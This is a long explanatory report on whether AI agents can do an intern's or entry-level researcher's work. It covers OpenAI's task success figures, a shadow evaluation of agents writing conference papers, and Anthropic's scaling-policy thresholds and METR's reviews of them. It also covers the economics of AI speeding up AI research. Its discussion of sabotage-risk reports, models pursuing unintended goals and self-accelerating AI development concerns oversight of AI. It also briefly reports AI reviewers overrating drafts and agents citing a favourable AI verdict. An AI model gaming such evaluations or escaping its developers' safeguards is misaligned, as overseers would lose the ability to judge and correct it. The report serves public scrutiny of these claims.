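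OpenAI has described at least one case of longer work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the company advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. They add that the model's 81-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. A single success also doesn't show how often agents fail at such work. METR (2026) warns more generally that reports of AI contributing to AI research favour successes, and that the size of the contribution is hard to compare with human effort.

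The announcement also doesn't compare the agents with human interns. Giving both the same 50 assignments, each lasting a few days, would have provided better evidence than spending data that the agents had reached intern level.

OpenAI also did not report an outside check. An independent group could judge the classifier's accuracy by reading a random sample of sessions, without repeating the research. Confidentiality makes this harder, but METR's investigation of Anthropic's internal data showed that it is possible. An outside check can still leave the public without the details. According to Naam, Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Naam also credits OpenAI with setting the standard for openness among AI companies. Because OpenAI published the September figures, outsiders could see that they stop at eight hours.

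### What OpenAI added in November

On 18 November OpenAI published an update with more detail on success rates by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those for launching them, and 25 per cent of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two more rates from the update, 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

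With differences this large, the overall success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, its success rate would be 52 per cent. If researchers learnt that monitoring went better and raised its share to 80 per cent, the rate would rise to 68 per cent with no change in the agent. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would lower the rate. OpenAI warned that part of the rise from March to October may reflect researchers' choice of tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

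It is also unclear whether the new rates count tasks completed with human help. OpenAI writes that agents complete these tasks "on their own", which suggests that a task finished after a correction doesn't count as a success. In that case the rates understate performance under the September definition, which allows direction. By October agents succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose over half of all successes still involve an intervention. If the 35 per cent covers only tasks completed without help, the total including helped tasks would be more than 70 per cent. If it already includes helped tasks, agents complete fewer than 18 per cent alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail 75 per cent of the tasks that involve code for running models, which is correct only if the rates include tasks completed with help.

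Agents were also running for much longer. Infobae reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times the figure for May. August's figure of 3.1 was per human workday, so the two can't be compared directly. If researchers work five days a week, October's figure is about eight per human workday. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at peak times, and over a tenth had at least 16.

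The November report came closer to comparing AI with a human colleague. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. That resembles the High level in OpenAI's safety rules, which also uses a mid-career engineer as its benchmark. The poll doesn't settle the intern claim, even though a mid-career engineer should be better than an intern, because it covered only 28 people and preferring the model is different from finding that it can do the engineer's work. A researcher can run many copies of a model at once, at any hour, and might prefer that to one engineer even if the engineer could do things that none of the copies can.

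OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas behind their work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

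The researchers still thought they were better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that people had to review closely before using it in larger experiments. One pre-training researcher was not at all confident that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Together, the two reports make the claim plausible for well-defined tasks of up to a day when a person is available to help, though much more so for some kinds of work than others. They support it much less for tasks of a few days. Naam's estimate that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes doesn't refute the claim, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate. But it means a supervisor would have to check nearly everything that takes longer.

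### Two research questions without a supervisor

Kirgis and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test of agents on research that takes days. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so agents could not look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data reaching a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. In what the team calls a shadow evaluation, they gave each paper's central question to an agent and asked the original authors to grade the result as conference reviewers.

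The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments, web access and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The team fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for clearer writing, but did not direct the research.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 is a strong rejection. The engineering went well, however. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

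The agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method was available. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

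The team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in case the tools around the first model had caused the problem. This agent found better data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Noam Brown has said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

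This doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, because the questions were open-ended and nobody directed the agents. The standard was also much higher than the one supervisors apply to interns, few of whom could write a paper worthy of a leading conference in six days without help. No intern attempted either question, so the study, like OpenAI's announcement, lacks a comparison with human interns. It covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and the team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team also could not test Fable 5, which Anthropic had deliberately limited in advanced AI research.

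The study does show how much depends on the phrase "well-defined". The agents could run the experiments, but they were poor at deciding which ones would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. The same agents may be very useful if a supervisor makes those decisions. A company that counts those decisions as "human direction" can therefore truthfully claim to have a research intern while people still do most of the work that distinguishes research from running experiments.

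The study also provides evidence on whether an AI classifier can judge research. The agents' built-in reviewers never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and they found many of the flaws the human experts found. But they mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and they listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones. An outside AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. OpenAI's classifier can judge a task more easily when it has a clear outcome, such as whether a program runs. Tasks that take a few days are less likely to have one, so the classifier is probably least reliable on those tasks, which are the part of the definition that most needs evidence.

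### Questions to ask of any such claim

1. Did the company define the milestone when it set the goal, or only when it announced success?
2. Which result concerns the longest or hardest work in the definition? If the definition covers tasks of several days, success on tasks of a few hours is not enough.
3. Would the figure rise if agents ran more slowly, failed more often or had more computing?
4. Who chose the tasks, how many were there, and how many did the company leave out because it couldn't establish the outcome?
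5. Does a success still count if a person corrected the agent, and how much of the thinking did that person do?
6. How did human interns do on the same tasks, with the same help?
7. Who besides the company has examined a sample of the work, including the failures?

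## Ruling out that it has been reached: Anthropic's entry-level researcher

OpenAI had to show that its agents could do a research intern's work, but when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to show that the model could not do the job of one of its own junior researchers. Anthropic's safety policy imposed extra duties once a model could do that job. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 could not, mainly on the basis of what 16 employees said when asked.

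Ruling out a capability is harder than demonstrating it. One convincing piece of work is evidence that a model can do something, but a failure might only mean that the testers wrote poor instructions, built poor tools or gave up too soon. Testers reduce this problem by using tasks that are easier than the job. If a model can't finish a four-hour programming task even with good tools, it can't do a job made up of such tasks. Once a model passes nearly every test, which researchers call saturation, the tests no longer show that it falls short of the job, but they don't show that it can do the job either.

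### How a junior researcher became a safety threshold

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy's early tests of autonomy used placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the second version, from October 2024, tied a threshold to the job of the company's entry-level, remote-only researcher. It also covered models that could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and better algorithms.

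In March 2025 Anthropic set separate levels for replacing junior researchers and for changing the pace of the whole field, with the first as the lower level. That made sense because a model could do the first well before the second. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company would add security protections at either level. The lower level also required an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explains how the company has reduced them.

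On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but said that ruling the level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whatever it decided about the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report the day it announced this decision. This made the decision less important, since Anthropic had already done much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

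### Sixteen employees and one question

Later that month, Anthropic relied on the same survey in its first Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all its models together. METR, which measures time horizons, reviewed the section on automated research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude models had by then saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its conclusion primarily on the survey.

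Anthropic's key question to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", its grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. This gave Anthropic a margin of safety, because a model could count before it was able to do the job. But employees had to forecast the effect of tools that nobody had built, which is harder than describing what the model could already do.

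Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR began its review in early March and published a summary on 8 May (METR, 2026). It wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and it asks readers to use the first. Anthropic could veto publication but did not ask for any redactions. METR wants to remove the veto from future reviews.

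### METR's objections to the survey

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. If all 16 had thought the model had a 40 per cent chance of matching a junior colleague by May, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

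Anthropic wanted to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low". A 40 per cent chance of replacing a junior researcher implies a lower chance of catastrophe, since a lot more would have to go wrong. But to show that the risk was very low, the report needed an argument about those later steps, which the survey could not provide.

The one-sided follow-up could also bias the result, even if nobody pressured the five. Suppose a company surveys 100 employees, 20 of whom think a model can do the job, and one in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The company would get 26 yes answers, 18 from people who meant yes and 8 from people who meant no. If it follows up only with those 26 and clears up the misunderstandings, 18 yes answers remain. It never contacts the two people who meant yes but answered no, so the final count is below the true figure of 20. Checking a random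 sample of the no answers as well would avoid this.

METR classed the follow-up as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. People may also find it harder to tell a colleague that a model is dangerous than to tick a box.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR considered this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up. One person matters here because a sample of 16 is persuasive mostly when it is unanimous, and Anthropic had resolved the only doubtful case in favour of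 its own conclusion. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected a correction.

The survey's wording also leaned towards a no. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's term for a tier of safeguards. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so employees would know which answer the company expected. METR thought the effect was probably small, but recommended neutral wording.

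Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had sincerely said no, the result would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 17 per cent of its staff disagreeing. A larger sample would fix that, but would not help if employees in general misjudge AI. Based on its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubts that people can judge such effects accurately from experience. It was especially sceptical that employees could estimate what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

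### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It based its agreement mainly on its own tests of the model, and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. It also drew on details that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes.

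Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Months of public use can show that a release was safe, but a company has to decide whether to release a model before that evidence exists. If Opus 4.6 had been able to do a junior researcher's job, the survey might well have produced the same result, and the public would have found out by using the model.

METR had objections to the argument around the survey that would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, because it assumed that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly, ideally with data comparing the fields.

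It also objected that progress could speed up dramatically without AI automating any whole job. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, researchers would still choose what to study, so none of their jobs would be fully automated, yet the research might move several times faster. Failing a job test is good evidence that a model can't replace a whole research department, since a model that can't replace one junior employee can't replace all of them, but it is much weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding the department up.

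### From one employee to the pace of progress

Anthropic had changed its threshold by the time METR published. Version 3 of its policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the entry-level researcher standard and made the rate of AI progress the main test. It also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

| Version | What the threshold covered |
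|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now at separate levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dramatic acceleration, described as fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with "progress" defined as progress in AI's overall capabilities |
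| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress for reasons that probably involve AI |

Anthropic made the April change because readers had interpreted the February wording in two ways, as AI doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or as AI doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments, their coding productivity doubles but AI progress speeds up by much less. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

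Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings as much progress as two normal years. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" computing grows ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if AI developers achieve that increase in one year.

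The new pace has to be double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further if it continues. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can decide that it has met the threshold before it has observed the doubling.

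The new threshold covers METR's example of people directing research that AI carries out, because it doesn't depend on whose job the AI has taken. Nobody has to decide which tasks are typical of a junior researcher, or how to compare a person with a model that is much better at some of those tasks and much worse at others. Anthropic can also base its verdict partly on test scores over several years, and so rely less on the opinions of 16 people.

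But the change removed an early warning. Doing one junior employee's job takes much less capability than replacing a whole research staff, and AI would probably be able to do that job well before it doubled the pace of progress. The lower threshold gave Anthropic a reason to strengthen its safeguards while there was still time to do so gradually. Anthropic acknowledges the gap and says in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

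The new threshold is also harder for outsiders to assess. Many people can roughly judge whether an AI could do a junior researcher's job, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic can say how fast its unreleased models are improving. Nobody can observe how fast they would have improved without AI, so that rate has to be estimated, and a small change in the estimate can change the verdict. For example, a gain of 30 points on some index in a year counts as doubled progress if a company's models would have gained 15 points without AI, but not if they would have gained 16.

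### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which partly covers the range between an ordinary assistant and the new threshold. It sorts the company's AI research work by how much of it AI does, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from start to finish after a general request, and people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the measured work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

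A survey whose result was "none of the participants" could not have shown this change. The answer to the entry-level question might have stayed at no between February and August while the share of work that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter. Someone who wants early warning would therefore prefer the index.

The 26 per cent is a share of work and can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people still spend time overseeing the tasks Claude leads, which lowers the gain, and Claude also helps with most of the rest, which raises it. The index could reach 50 per cent with very little acceleration if people still did the slowest steps themselves.

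The index isn't a job test either. An entry-level researcher also works from general requests under supervision, so AL4 is roughly how a junior employee works. But the headline figure doesn't separate junior work from senior work, and Claude could reach 26 per cent by leading a lot of routine engineering and very little research. If Anthropic published the index for the tasks it used to give new researchers, readers could see how close Claude was to the milestone the company abandoned.

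Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and tests of automated graders for paid work have found that models tend to overrate work like their own. Also, if a newer Claude gave higher ratings than an older one, the index would rise even if the work stayed the same. The company could measure this by having both models rate the same sample of tasks and having people rate some of them too. Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish similar figures, but it acknowledges that the companies have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

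### Anthropic's current finding

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to apply the more detailed threshold. According to Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating again. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low in February to low.

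METR reviewed the section on automated research again, this time with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Whether a result this close to the threshold of 2 falls above or below it depends almost entirely on how Anthropic estimates the pace without AI.

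Estimates of the speed-up kept rising in the autumn. By Zvi's account, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at at least 1.5 times in September, the card for a later Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR measured about 1.9 in November. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders who plot only the public ones can still argue that the pace has hardly changed. This is a serious drawback of a threshold based on internal progress.

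Anthropic's formal finding appeared in its prospectus, the document it has to file before selling shares to the public. In the original version, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. In an amendment of 10 November, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

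The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. This is compatible with the prospectus because the card assesses one model, while the prospectus covers the models Anthropic expects to build. Under the old job threshold, a company could have tested one model and given one answer, but when a threshold applies to a trend, the company may cross it between releases without any particular model being responsible.

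Test scores improve only after the research behind a model is finished, so counting expected progress lets a company apply its safeguards before then. But it also means outsiders have to accept a forecast they can't examine. According to Zinner, Anthropic removed the forecasts for future models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

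Anthropic's incentives are mixed too. It announced the finding even though it brings extra duties, but a company about to sell shares has to warn investors about risks, and telling them that its research has sped up does it little harm.

On the day METR published its findings, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own report "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of progress at Anthropic and where the company stands against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The prospectus disclosed the finding five days later. As of 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and in the amendment Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. Outsiders could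 check the finding against later models only if the full report gave the baseline Anthropic uses, the acceleration it expects and the date by which it expects it.

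## Deciding whether reaching it would transform research or the economy

An AI could pass the intern test and barely speed up a company's product releases, because interns' tasks are only part of the work. The effect depends on how large that part is, how much faster AI does it, and whether people can reorganise the rest of the work to take advantage. AI can also speed up research without taking over any job.

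### Speeding up part of a process

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives the gain from speeding up part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI can do, and s is how many times faster those tasks go with AI. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do half the work ten times as fast. That half shrinks from 50 days to 5 and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If AI can do 80 per cent of the work, that part shrinks from 80 days to 8, and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

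| Share of the work AI can do | AI does it twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The last column shows the limit on the speedup, 1 / (1 − f), which depends only on the share of work left to people. People's tasks take 20 days of the 28-day project. Making the AI another ten times faster would save only about a week, while teaching it to do half of what people still do would save nine days.

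For the intern milestone, f, the share of work the AI speeds up, is larger than interns' share of the payroll, because experienced engineers also fix bugs and write tests. If such work takes up 30 per cent of a software company's engineering time, an AI that does it ten times as fast makes engineering about 1.37 times as fast overall. But s, the speed-up on that work, has to include the time people spend helping the AI and checking its work. On GDPval, reviewing GPT-5's output and redoing the failures cut its speed-up from 90 times to 1.12. With s at 1.12, the company's engineering would be about 3 per cent faster.

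### How cheap copies could get round the limit

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but a company with thousands of cheap agents has no reason to do that. A researcher who can run only one experiment a week has to choose it carefully, which takes the kind of judgement that AI still lacks. With 20 agents, the same researcher can run small versions of 20 experiments and keep the two that work, so careful choice matters less. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

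Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. OpenAI's researchers already each run several workdays' worth of AI agent time per day, though this figure measures running time, not results.

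But running more experiments can substitute for judgement only where ideas take little computing and effort to test and it is easy to tell whether they worked. Twenty experiments use twenty times the computing of one, and somebody has to read the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments, and both of the agents' papers still failed.

Anthropic's coding figures provide a rough test of how strictly engineers' other work limits the gains from faster coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review, then even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code, because the other work would fill the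 whole day. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work is not such a strict limit or that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took the first view. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. In the textbook middle case, where people can partly replace other work with more code and still spend half their time on each, eight times the code gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the output.

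Anthropic is closer to the second view, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity and not quality. AI tends to write longer code, and people write throwaway programs when doing so takes no effort. A reader of Kwa's note raised another doubt, that product development teams could now test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Other METR staff also disagree with Kwa, so his result is best read as what the code figures would imply if the extra code were as good as the old.

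### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing, algorithmic efficiency, staffing, code output and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few data requests.

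METR's main public measurement compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newest scores come from three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October.

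The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration, or that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, with a different argument. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and Ord argues that larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Without that jump, the slope since October 2025 is much less steep. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but ended up convinced by the result.

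METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times applies only to well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. Outsiders can be fairly confident that progress has sped up, but much less confident that it has doubled.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Since the overall speed-up is 1.9 times, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it has lasted.

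The timing is also some evidence that AI contributed, since the scores began to climb faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time. However, METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, the timing is weak evidence, and the case for AI depends mainly on what has happened since.

People still run the research, and staff told METR that AI speeds it up mostly by assisting them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. An intern-level AI fits that description, since an intern also helps with work that somebody else directs.

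In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The formula shows how a company whose staff work 12 times as fast could still progress only twice as fast. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median Anthropic researcher claimed a twofold gain from Opus 4.6 in February. Suppose these estimates are right but apply to only half of what determines progress, and the other half is things like waiting for experiments to finish. A twofold gain then speeds up progress by 1.33 times, and a twelvefold gain speeds it up by 1.85 times, which is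 close to METR's figure. A 24-fold gain would speed it up by only 1.92 times. If METR or Anthropic later measures progress at well over twice the old pace, the share of the work that AI can't speed up must be smaller than half, or shrinking.

The estimates are probably too high. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times, when researchers using Mythos were claiming 4 times. Todd adds that AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour.

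### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, but after Anthropic's cuts, METR could describe most of its best evidence only in general terms. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that he did not want to help other developers go faster and that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive.

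Critics of the 1.9 figure are therefore mostly disputing the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, made this point in reply to Ord. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. A reader who trusts METR should move their estimate some way towards 2, but less far than if the evidence were public.

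Even the full report would have left a gap, because Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too high, but it also notes that benchmark scores have sometimes understated real progress. For instance, AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

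### When a feedback loop keeps itself going

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, need not get faster and faster, contrary to a common assumption. It distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to its later development, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing. Most technologies have feedback loops. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example, but chip companies have also needed ever more engineers and money to keep improving them.

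Whether a loop sustains an acceleration depends mainly on how much a better AI adds to research and how much extra research each further improvement takes. Both are elasticities, which measure how many per cent one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. For example, a hypothetical company takes 12 months to develop its first model. Each new model makes its research 1.5 times as productive, but the easy improvements run out, so each model takes twice as much research as the last. The second model takes 16 months (12 × 2 ÷ 1.5) and the third about 21. If each model made research 2.5 times as productive instead, the second would take 9.6 months and the third 7.7.

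When AI helps build its successor, progress may or may not speed up by itself. It might not even if AI did all the research, which is why Cunningham and his co-authors object to treating full automation as sufficient for such a speed-up. Full automation may not be necessary either, if AI can raise the productivity of a mixed team of humans and AI by enough.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao, have observed that AI now contributes to research but takes only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach two metres quickly strips the lower branches, but people on ladders then pick the rest as slowly as before until somebody builds a taller robot. A burst of progress after a new model arrives could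 therefore mean that agents are collecting the improvements within their reach, in which case extrapolating from it would overestimate future progress. If more capable agents keep arriving quickly enough, though, the bursts merge into a faster trend.

We cannot determine from METR's figure of 1.9 which kind of loop Anthropic has. The computing Anthropic used for training was still growing, though no faster than before, and Cunningham's definition requires progress to accelerate without that growth. A single step up from one constant rate of progress to another is also different from continuing acceleration. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, and it thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it says it is not confident.

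In principle, a company could settle the question by holding its staff and computing constant for a year while it kept improving its agents, then checking whether its models improved faster at the end of the year than at the start. No leading company is likely to do this. The best substitute is to estimate the elasticities from internal records, much of which Anthropic has withheld.

### More code without many more products

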